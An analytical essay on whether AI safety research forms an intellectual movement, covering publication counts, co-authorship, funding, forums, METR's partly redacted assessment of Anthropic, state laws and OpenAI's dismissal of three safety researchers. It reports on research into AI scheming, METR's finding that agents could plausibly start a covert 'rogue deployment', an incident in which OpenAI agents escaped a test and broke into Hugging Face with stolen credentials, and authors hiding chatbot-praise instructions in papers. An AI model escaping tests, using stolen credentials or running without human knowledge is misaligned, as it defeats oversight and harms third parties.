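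By this method the universities wrote the equivalent of 438 safety papers, or 63% of the total, and the companies wrote 255. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. In generative AI as a whole, the universities had 70% of the papers but only 40% of the citations, averaging 22 citations per paper against 78 for the companies. The real gap is probably wider, because the data omit about 13,000 citations of one OpenAI paper.

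The 63% depends on which institutions Strauss and colleagues chose. Including a seventh university would have raised it, and far more universities do this research than there are leading AI companies. The citation result is more reliable because ETO found something similar with a different sample. When ETO counted only highly cited articles, Google came first, ahead of Stanford and MIT.

Citations are an imperfect guide to who has the best ideas. A company's paper may be cited thousands of times because it describes a method behind a widely studied product. Strauss and colleagues note that academics often establish the basic concepts that companies later refine.

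### Who works with whom

Co-authorship is another way to judge where the field lies in relation to universities. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, describes AI safety as a "space between fields" and a "trading zone". The historian Peter Galison introduced the second term to explain how physicists and engineers with different training and aims could work together. Like traders from two cultures, they needed to agree on the exchange but not on what the goods meant to each side. In AI safety, a company might offer computing power and access to models, while a university offers students and academic respectability. The professor may want a publication and the company a safer product, and they can work together without adopting each other's view of the risk.

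Social science doctoral students built a co-authorship network from 200 papers published between 2015 and 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors were connected through some chain of co-authors, so universities and companies don't form separate networks. Elite universities were the most central institutions, meaning they had many ties to other well-connected institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced more papers than any other single institution but were much less central, because their staff wrote mostly with colleagues at their own company.

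Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of those who most often linked other authors in the network. Most had changed sector in mid-career.

The choice of papers may exaggerate the universities' importance. The students wanted the papers that practitioners regard as the canon, and checked their selection against four reading lists, including one from the Berkeley centre and one from a Harvard course. A reader also pointed out that training fellowships such as MATS use mentors from other institutions, and the students agreed that fellows may give their graduate programme as their affiliation. Some work that a nonprofit organised and paid for would then look like university work. MATS alone has contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as are in the whole network.

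The companies' isolation may also have little to do with safety. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) examined preprints across AI and found that, in a typical month, academics and company researchers wrote together between a third and a half as often as they would have if authors mixed at random. The companies do still work with outsiders. In the conference database, Google DeepMind's staff appear on 107 safety papers, but DeepMind led only 42 of them.

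A trading zone also needs exchange between lines of research, and there may be little of it. In a comment on *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, a forum post that introduces the idea of trading zones, a reader says that technical approaches to AI safety have so far developed mostly in isolation.

If AI safety is a trading zone, it fits SIM theory poorly, because people in it can get money from one field, prestige from another and equipment from a third without persuading people in any of those fields.

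### The neighbour with a university home

AI ethics has a clearer academic base than AI safety. It has two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, both founded in 2018. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) took 1,775 ethics papers from their proceedings. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

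They then had a language model score each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field without really combining the two, 59 tried to bridge them and 32 were openly confrontational. Disengagement may only reflect a paper's topic. A paper about a new way to test a model, for example, may have no reason to discuss bias in hiring. The small number of confrontational papers suggests that the public quarrel between the two camps takes place mostly outside the research literature.

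The network that Roytburg and Miller built also looks less divided on closer inspection. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random, so the separation is real but not dramatic. They also warned that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the camps. That share was already 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the shape of the network rather than from the dispute. Half of the 4,564 authors had used terms from both fields in their papers.

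The share of AI safety that lies outside universities depends partly on whether the field includes research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues found that, among the institutions they tracked, only academic researchers still paid attention to these topics, so including them makes the field look more academic.

### Money and the choice of problems

Universities matter least as a source of money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated in November, lists private funders and estimates what each gives to AI safety. Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million in 2025, nearly three-quarters of the listed funders' total. The bulletin's compiler expects Coefficient Giving to give $1 billion in 2026 and the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, to give $250 million. These figures are rough, and they count some money twice because funders give to one another. They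 also leave out government budgets and companies' spending on their own safety teams.

These sums show who can decide which work happens, but not where it happens, because a private grant can pay for a university laboratory. That power has limits. Coefficient Giving appears, under its old name, in the acknowledgments of only 120 of the 2,328 conference papers (about 5%), though no other philanthropic funder appears in more than 10.

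It is hard to say who sets the agenda. Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release. They blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk. They say this philosophy spread through the companies and eventually reached academia through centres at Berkeley and Stanford. That order is doubtful because Bostrom's Oxford institute and the Berkeley centre both opened years before Anthropic, so universities helped create the agenda that companies now dominate.

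*A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces 18 lines of research through 323 events since 2005. It finds that funding and research attention rarely coincide, and that one often trails the other by years. Data on grants in 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to which problems researchers are working on that year.

### Whether the field is moving into universities

AI safety has been moving away from universities, judging by the new organisations on the list, although the conference papers show the opposite trend. Of the 604 technical FTEs on the list, 243 are at organisations founded in 2023 or later. Only 3 of those 243 are in a university group, or 8 if the Prague group counts as one. Among the older organisations that are still active, universities have 128 of 361 FTEs, or 35%.

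Closures add to this impression. Of the three technical groups the list marks as closed in 2024, two were at universities: the Future of Humanity Institute and Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University. Arb Research now lists Bowman among the team leaders at Anthropic.

Founding dates are biased against universities, however, because a professor who gradually moves from ordinary machine learning to safety founds no organisation, and the person compiling the list may never notice. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, a forum discussion, the person who made the headcounts guessed that academic safety work had grown faster than the staff of new effective altruist organisations.

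The conference papers support that guess. The known safety organisations published more every year, but researchers outside them increased their output much faster.

Most likely, the subject is entering universities while the movement's own organisations continue to grow mostly outside them. This makes the claim about secure academic posts hard to assess, because Frickel and Gross meant posts for a movement's members, and none of these counts can separate members from other people who find the problems worth solving.

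## Observation and interviews: how the field produces and checks knowledge

In a 2024 paper, Shazeda Ahmed, who studies AI and society, and four colleagues at Princeton tried to describe how people in AI safety decide what to believe, which counts of staff and papers can't show. They called the field an "epistemic community", a network of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge, whoever employs them.

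### Four sites

Ahmed and colleagues used qualitative methods to study how this community keeps itself going. They mapped its ideas and institutions, then looked closely at four sites: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the Overthink podcast, that they started in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, to see who did AI safety work. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, had set up the fund to support effective altruist causes, and it closed when his exchange went bankrupt later that year.

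Online community-building includes career advice as well as forums. The website 80,000 Hours ranks causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and its job board lists positions at AI companies and in the British government. A newcomer can therefore find both a reason to worry about AI and a list of employers there. Ahmed pointed out that the site's original case for AI safety depended on the subject being neglected, which it no longer is.

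Forecasting means estimating when advanced AI will arrive and what it might do. A forecast expresses a worry as a number that a donor or an official can use, so it reaches people who would never read a forum. Ahmed wondered what people who expected either utopia or disaster within three to five years would say once those years had passed. The forecasts of rapid technical progress have held up well since then, but nobody can score the forecasts of disaster yet.

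Research papers often appear on the forums without peer review, and Ahmed said people build on each other's work very quickly because they think the problem is urgent. Prize competitions, in which a donor offers money for the best answer to a question, can bring in outsiders. But the donor also writes the question and chooses the judges, so newcomers can win without having any say in which questions are worth asking.

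Ahmed and colleagues inferred from this that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They also thought that the community's ideas would survive criticism because its members had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

This is good evidence that such a community exists, but weaker evidence of how much of AI safety it covers. A sample drawn from an effective altruist fund's grants will include many effective altruists. Most of the safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences in 2026 had no visible link to the movement's organisations, and a study that started from those papers might have described a much looser field.

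### How an epistemic community differs from a movement

An epistemic community needs members who share values and methods. It doesn't need an opponent, so weather forecasters could form one even though nobody resists weather forecasting. A SIM needs an opponent and a programme of change, but its members needn't share methods.

A person can therefore belong to the community without belonging to the movement, or the reverse. An engineer on a company's safety team may read the forums, trust the forecasts and spend weekends with other safety researchers, yet want nothing that the employer or other computer scientists would oppose. A professor who wants computer science to take the risk of extinction seriously, but thinks forecasting is guesswork, belongs to the movement and barely to the community.

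For AI safety, the idea of an epistemic community has one clear advantage over SIM theory. The community that Ahmed and colleagues describe extends across employers, while SIM theory treats industry as an outside influence. But their concept doesn't explain why the community grew when it did, or what success would mean for it.

Its members may also share less than the definition requires. Ahmed told Overthink about people who wore effective altruist merchandise but said they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community. Most of Ahmed's interviewees were earnest, but some didn't accept longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions now. Many seemed to want a place to discuss these subjects and have others take them seriously. That sounds more like Frickel and Gross's Proposition 3, on sustained contact with recruits, than agreement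 on a doctrine.

Methods vary too, at least in the wider field. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research on human subjects, such as experiments and interviews with people who use AI. Nearly everyone thought such research was valuable in principle, but technical researchers tended to value it less than the others did, and they collaborated less across disciplines. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric".

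Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, and about 70% of those surveyed were academics. The people who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in research on human subjects. This sample should be unusually open to other people's methods, so the field as a whole may be more divided than it suggests. However, the sample includes ethics researchers, who have their own traditions, so it can't show whether the narrower group that Ahmed and colleagues studied shares a method.

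### Forums, friends and company reviewers

Transformer, in its reporting on the field's insularity, says that many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong. The more selective AI Alignment Forum admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, which they can do by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that doing alignment research for a living is not enough to get in.

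David Krueger, a Montreal professor, once listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. The first reason is the most worrying, because researchers who believe it see no need for sceptical readers.

Hiring can work in a similar way. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, said it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than a stranger from the internet. This happens in other fields too, but it matters more in AI safety, where many recruits meet through training fellowships and a few donors pay for both the fellowships and the jobs.

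METR, the nonprofit that tests advanced models, is an example of how close these ties can be. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. When Transformer published its article, Christiano was head of safety at the American government's AI testing centre and was married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor. METR had also hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such ties in good faith, but they create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest.

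Companies filter research in a different way, by restricting what their staff can publish. Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind began doing this around 2022, as they turned to selling products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts. They commented mostly on how a paper would look and rarely on whether it was right. A former researcher said that claims about how good AI would be had to clear a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

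If that is accurate, readers could get a false impression even if every published paper were honest. Suppose a company's researchers complete 20 sound studies, ten reassuring and ten worrying. If nine of the reassuring studies and four of the worrying ones pass review, 69% of the published studies will be reassuring, compared with 50% of those completed. An outsider can't correct for this without knowing how many studies the company held back.

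This evidence comes from one or two anonymous people at one company, and former employees may have grievances. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he thought this would be harder now.

### In defence of the parallel system

Safety researchers have good reasons for working this way. If they expect AI to change the world within a few years, the months it takes to get a paper accepted are a long delay. They can get a detailed public reply on a forum within days, usually in good faith. Those at companies can also work on unreleased models that no university referee has used.

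Academic peer review also has problems. Reviewing for machine-learning conferences is hard and unpaid, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to a chatbot. ICML, a leading conference, has condemned this practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that would make a chatbot praise them. Most machine-learning researchers now post their papers online before any referee has seen them. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. Critics should therefore compare the forums with peer review as it works in computer science, which is a much lower standard than peer review at its best.

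This answers the complaint about peer review better than the complaint about insularity. Any hostile engineer with a few free hours can challenge a paper that circulates on social media, while a forum post mostly attracts people who already accept that the subject matters. Those readers may find every mistake in the argument without ever questioning its premises. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle human language, complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods, which is a real but modest problem.

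Insiders have made similar criticisms. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024, in which some researchers named insularity and a lack of independent thinking among the community's mistakes. The interviewer had asked participants to give their own views rather than defer to others. The participants may not be representative.

### Who counts as an expert

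An outside check is useful only if people agree on which outsiders know enough to do it. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, examined how effective altruists decide what to fund. For AI safety, they drew on 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism, a movement to transform the human condition through technology. These interviews took place in the San Francisco Bay Area and three English cities between 2016 and 2021. They added 15 interviews on AI safety.

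Their best example is how Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, changed his mind about MIRI. In 2011 he declined to recommend a grant to it, although he agreed with many of its most controversial views. He knew little about AI, so he looked to people who should have known more, and few of them endorsed MIRI. A few years later, after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an open letter on AI risk appeared, he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. As far as he knew, nobody had thought more about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI $14 million.

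Karnofsky relied on experts both times, but he had changed his view of who the experts were. The change was reasonable, since few computer scientists had studied the question. But it also removed the main outside check on MIRI's claims, because he now considered the people making those claims the best qualified to judge them.

Effective altruists seem aware of the problem. One of the people Taillandier and colleagues interviewed asked how far a clever non-expert can get by reading, and another called expected-value estimates about the distant future "kind of like magic numbers". A graduate student in computer science doubted the case for AI safety because it seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking more about the moral importance of future people, which gives a reason to care about a risk but isn't evidence that the risk is real.

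A computer science professor said that a better person might spend more time on AI safety, but that he or she would lose funding and support fewer students. This is direct evidence of the resistance that Frickel and Gross's definition requires, but it is out of date because students are now asking universities to teach the subject.

### The chimpanzees and the schemers

None of this shows that insularity has led AI safety researchers into error. A 2025 paper that Transformer quotes at length comes closest to making that charge. It compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Several teams reported that chimpanzees could combine signs into something like sentences. Herbert Terrace, who led one of the projects, studied videotapes of a chimpanzee called Nim and concluded in 1979 that Nim had mostly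 been imitating its teachers.

The paper argues that people who worry about rogue AI may be too quick to see it in ambiguous behaviour. Most papers on scheming also come from a small, overlapping group of people who already believed that extremely powerful AI was close, which increases the danger of groupthink. The paper calls for more careful research because the risk might be serious.

The analogy is limited because a researcher can run the same model a thousand times and change one sentence of its instructions, whereas nobody could raise a second Nim under slightly different conditions. Claims about scheming should therefore be easier to test than claims about apes, if other people have access to the model. The evidence has also grown since 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes work in which the nonprofit's staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google,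 Meta and OpenAI. They concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. METR belongs to the same close community, so readers who accept the paper's point about groupthink will want somebody else to repeat the work.

Interviews and reporting can't settle whether the groupthink is real. They are good at recording what people do and how they justify it, such as why they post on forums or hire their friends, but they are a poor guide to how common these habits are, because journalists look for striking cases and researchers interview whoever agrees to talk. To find out whether insularity causes mistakes, an independent team would have to retest claims about AI behaviour from both forums and refereed papers, and compare how many from each fail.

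### When the decisive evidence is private

Outsiders can't retest a claim if they can't see the evidence. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

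METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the text, and the report begins by disclosing that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster.

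Readers can still examine some of the numbers. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark score, METR found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader with only these figures could believe that the pace of progress had hardly increased or had nearly tripled. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

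METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team cannot examine this evidence to see whether it reaches a different conclusion, as it could in most sciences. Readers therefore have to decide whether to trust METR, which makes the field's overlapping jobs, friendships and funding relevant to a technical result.

METR's record offers some reassurance, because in this case at least it criticized Anthropic publicly without losing its access. In May 2026 METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR thought that a survey of how people used the company's models was too small and poorly framed to show much about the level of risk. Anthropic still let METR's staff in that August. On the day of the November assessment, METR also released its *Review of the "Risks from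 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's access also gave outsiders a more precise figure for how much AI was speeding up research than Anthropic had published. The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A strict journal might well have rejected a paper with most of its key evidence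 missing, and outsiders would then not have known how close the company was to its own threshold.

Anthropic lent its data to people it trusted and decided what they could repeat. The close ties that Transformer criticises may help make such access possible. A hostile professor with no friends in the industry would probably find it harder to get permission to spend eleven weeks inside an AI company.

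### Proposals for stricter rules

Some researchers want the field to adopt formal standards of evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the habits of ordinary AI research don't suit safety claims. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and they measure its average performance. A safety researcher has to show that a system won't do something, even rarely or when someone is trying to make it. A 99.9% success rate may be excellent evidence that a system is capable, but a safety researcher is most concerned with the 0.1% of cases that failed. An advanced model might also hide its faults during a test, so even a pass is hard to interpret.

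Navaie proposes eight principles, including registering a study's plan in advance, reporting failures as well as successes, and keeping a running list of what remains uncertain. The most demanding is that anyone making a major safety claim should commission at least one independent team to try to disprove it. Authors who have to keep something secret should list what they are withholding, explain why, say how a reviewer could get access, and set a condition for reconsidering. METR's November assessment already does part of this by including a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

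To see how far current practice falls short, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five practices.

| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 | 2–40% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |
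| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0–28% |

The contrast between the first and last rows fits the interviews. People in this field readily admit that they might be wrong, as Taillandier and colleagues also found, but they less often arrange for someone else to check. Independent replication takes much more effort than writing a paragraph about doubts, since it requires another team, months of work and access to the model.

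The pilot covered only ten papers, and Navaie rated them alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. A larger study with two raters is under way. The zero in the last row is also weak evidence of a problem, because a paper can rarely cite a replication of its own main result. Other people usually attempt one only after the paper appears. Papers in biology or economics might also score close to zero, but the pilot had no comparison group.

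Even so, the case for replication is stronger in AI safety than in many sciences. The informal self-correction that Peterson and Panofsky's journal editors described works only if somebody notices failures. If a company wrongly concludes that a safeguard will hold against a very capable system, the first visible failure could be the disaster the safeguard was meant to prevent.

Getting anyone to follow the rules is the harder problem. Navaie recognises that the first laboratory to adopt them would take on burdens that its rivals avoid. Journals can't enforce the rules as they can in psychology, because researchers can post their work on a forum without an editor's consent. Donors come closest to having that power. Coefficient Giving could make independent replication a condition of its grants and pay for it, which would change practice at many nonprofits and some universities. But it couldn't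 impose that condition on the companies' own safety teams, whose evidence is the hardest for outsiders to check.

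## The record of public action: whether AI safety is a social movement

Journals and donors have little power over AI companies, so some people in AI safety have appealed to voters, legislators and the companies' own staff. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, asked whether the field was a loose collection of worried people or a movement that could mobilise popular support. By then, an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development had attracted press coverage but had not led to a moratorium. Since then, campaigners have protested outside company offices, three American states have passed laws on advanced AI, and OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers in a public dispute.

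### Four differences from a social movement

Frickel and Gross modelled SIMs on social movements but distinguished the two. In *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, Little compares their question with one that Doug McAdam, Sidney Tarrow and Charles Tilly asked about when normally apathetic or frightened people "explode into the streets, put down their tools, or mount the barricades". People pursuing a SIM seldom do any of these things. The table lists the distinctions that Frickel and Gross drew, as *R5* records them.

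| | Social movement | SIM |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Nationwide, with many people and much publicity | Far fewer people, less money and less publicity |
| Goals | Changes across society | Narrower changes that most people may never notice |
| Stakes | Sometimes prison or death | Mainly professional reputation |
| Leaders | Often middle class, rarely from the social elite | Usually intellectuals of high status |

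Frickel and Gross argued that universities value intellectual progress, which gives them some reason to tolerate dissenters, while states value order above all. They therefore expected successful scientific/intellectual movements (SIMs) to rely on "mundane actions directed at contentious ends", such as editing a journal. The boundary between SIMs and social movements is not sharp, since even tenured evolutionary biologists hired communicators and courted journalists.

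### Wide concern and small crowds

In March 2026, campaigners held a protest called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. A mass movement normally has many more marchers than employees, but even 200 protesters would be less than a fifth of the roughly 1,100 full-time staff counted at AI safety organisations in 2025.

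A larger group of 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by the three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Campaign groups have also been growing. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, drew national headlines in Britain in 2025 with a campaign against Google DeepMind.

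Opinion polls suggest a far larger pool of possible supporters. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) describes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

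But in a 2025 Seismic poll cited by Transformer, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Both results can be right, because someone can feel real concern about extinction when a pollster mentions it and still worry more about losing a job. The Quinnipiac poll also followed a summer in which AI agents broke into several companies.

So public concern about AI is on the scale of a social movement, but participation in AI safety is on the scale of a SIM. The polls can't show how many worried people would act, or whether they would join the AI safety movement rather than one about jobs or data centres.

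### Large demands and modest laws

The March protesters wanted the heads of AI companies to promise to pause development if everyone else paused too. Ordinary people would probably notice a pause, because new models would stop appearing.

State AI laws are much less visible. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

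California's SB 53 resembles the narrow achievements of a SIM in that a Californian could live under it for years without knowing it exists. But the law binds companies whether or not engineers accept the ideas behind it, a power that a SIM working by persuading scholars does not have.

It is unclear how much credit AI safety campaigners deserve for any of this. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Leicht attributes the vote to popular opposition that reached the Senate through the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and thinks PauseAI's part was tiny by comparison. The vote left states free to pass laws like SB 53, but much of the pressure behind it came from people with no connection to AI safety.

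### What dissent costs

The clearest evidence on stakes comes from OpenAI. The company parted ways with three researchers and first said that they had violated its protocols (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 1 October 2026).

Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

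Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of a press leak. They feared that "conduct that was considered normal last month" had become grounds for sudden dismissal, leaving their former colleagues unable to tell what the rules were. On X, Balesni said more bluntly that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

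OpenAI rejected this account. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The researchers also worried that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denied (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

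OpenAI's public statement gave no details of what the three had shared, so outsiders can't check either account. Both could be partly true, because a company may have a clear written policy that staff and managers routinely ignore, then start enforcing it when the information becomes embarrassing. If OpenAI is entirely right, we can learn little from the case about the career risks of activism, because most companies dismiss people who mishandle secrets. If the researchers are right, then cooperating with an outside evaluator, which seems about as routine as editing a journal, can end a career at a leading company.

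Either way, the stakes were different from those in Frickel and Gross's account. The three lost their salaries and their access to unreleased models, but nobody went to prison, and their reputations among other safety researchers may even have improved. Frickel and Gross's explanation still works quite well if we add a third kind of institution, the company, to their two. A company values control of its information and punishes people who threaten that control.

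In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to resign. This is closer to a strike than to anything that normally happens within a discipline.

Whether mass resignation is good advice depends on what safety staff achieve by staying. Korbak and colleagues argued that such staff see the risks before anyone else and need outside experts to help address them. If so, mass resignation would remove the people best placed to see the risks. But they are little help to outsiders if they can't talk to them, and the dismissals made that a more realistic worry. The effect also depends on how many leave at once. If fifty people who are hard to replace left in the same week, their company might have to change its plans, but if they left gradually over two years, it could replace them with people who worried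 less.

### Who leads

The leaders of AI safety's public campaigns have varied backgrounds. Holly Elmore founded the American branch of PauseAI. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the March protest, was a fellow in a programme for people who make online videos about AI risk. John Sherman, the president of the AI Risk Network, spent decades in television and video production in Baltimore and took up AI risk after reading a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time*. Unlike Bengio, none of the three fits the description of a high-status intellectual in computer science.

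According to *R5*, Frickel and Gross predicted that younger thinkers were more likely to lead a SIM that stays within its intellectual field, while older thinkers were more likely to lead one with ties to a social movement, because older thinkers can survive the damage to their careers. Bengio's appeal fits this prediction, since a famous professor risks little by attacking AI companies. The protest leaders don't fit it, but they had no academic careers to damage.

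This is the least informative of the four comparisons, because whether someone has "high status" depends on which group is judging. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at the March protest, and he and Yudkowsky had met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's office the month before. They are among the most eminent people on LessWrong, but many computer scientists would give them no special standing.

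### The argument over a mass movement

Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argued that people in AI safety should not try to build a popular movement. Shortly afterwards, in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public.

One of his arguments is that a popular movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, as the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union had, but useful AI policy keeps changing as the technology does. If campaigners had built a movement around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold for training compute, their demand would have been unworkable by 2025. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. AI safety has no such measure, so a leader who changed the demand would struggle to show members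 that the new one still served the cause.

He also expects other causes to take over the movement. Most people who dislike AI are worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and any large movement would have to recruit them. They might then reasonably expect it to work on those concerns.

A less familiar argument concerns authenticity. Politicians took the opposition to the 2025 moratorium seriously because it looked spontaneous. If 5,000 people write to a senator, the senator cares less about their votes than about the many more voters who may feel the same way. Once it emerges that a few donors paid to organise the letters, they are no longer evidence of what other voters feel. Leicht fears that politicians would then discount spontaneous support too.

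Finally, he worries about what sociologists call the radical flank effect. Radical groups can make moderate ones look reasonable, but only if the public sees the two as clearly separate. In AI safety they often have the same donors. In an extreme case, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

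Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, favours a broader base. McCoy told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that organised constituencies will shape the result. The industry already has Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, which has reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy thinks AI safety can match that only by allying with people who care about jobs, surveillance and children. People who have seen the Seismic poll are not persuaded by Leicht's fear that other causes would push extinction aside, because extinction is already at the bottom of the public's list of concerns.

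Transformer's essay also suggests that political organising gives angry people a better outlet than violence. The April attack is weak support for this, because the suspect had apparently found a campaign group and spent a long time in its chat, though one case can't refute the idea.

Events since Leicht wrote partly support each side. The claim that working through experts has failed looks too strong, because California, New York and Illinois all have laws on advanced AI even though there is still no mass movement for AI safety. But these laws mostly require disclosure and audits, and nothing in the record suggests that expert advice alone could get a legislature to make companies stop developing advanced AI.

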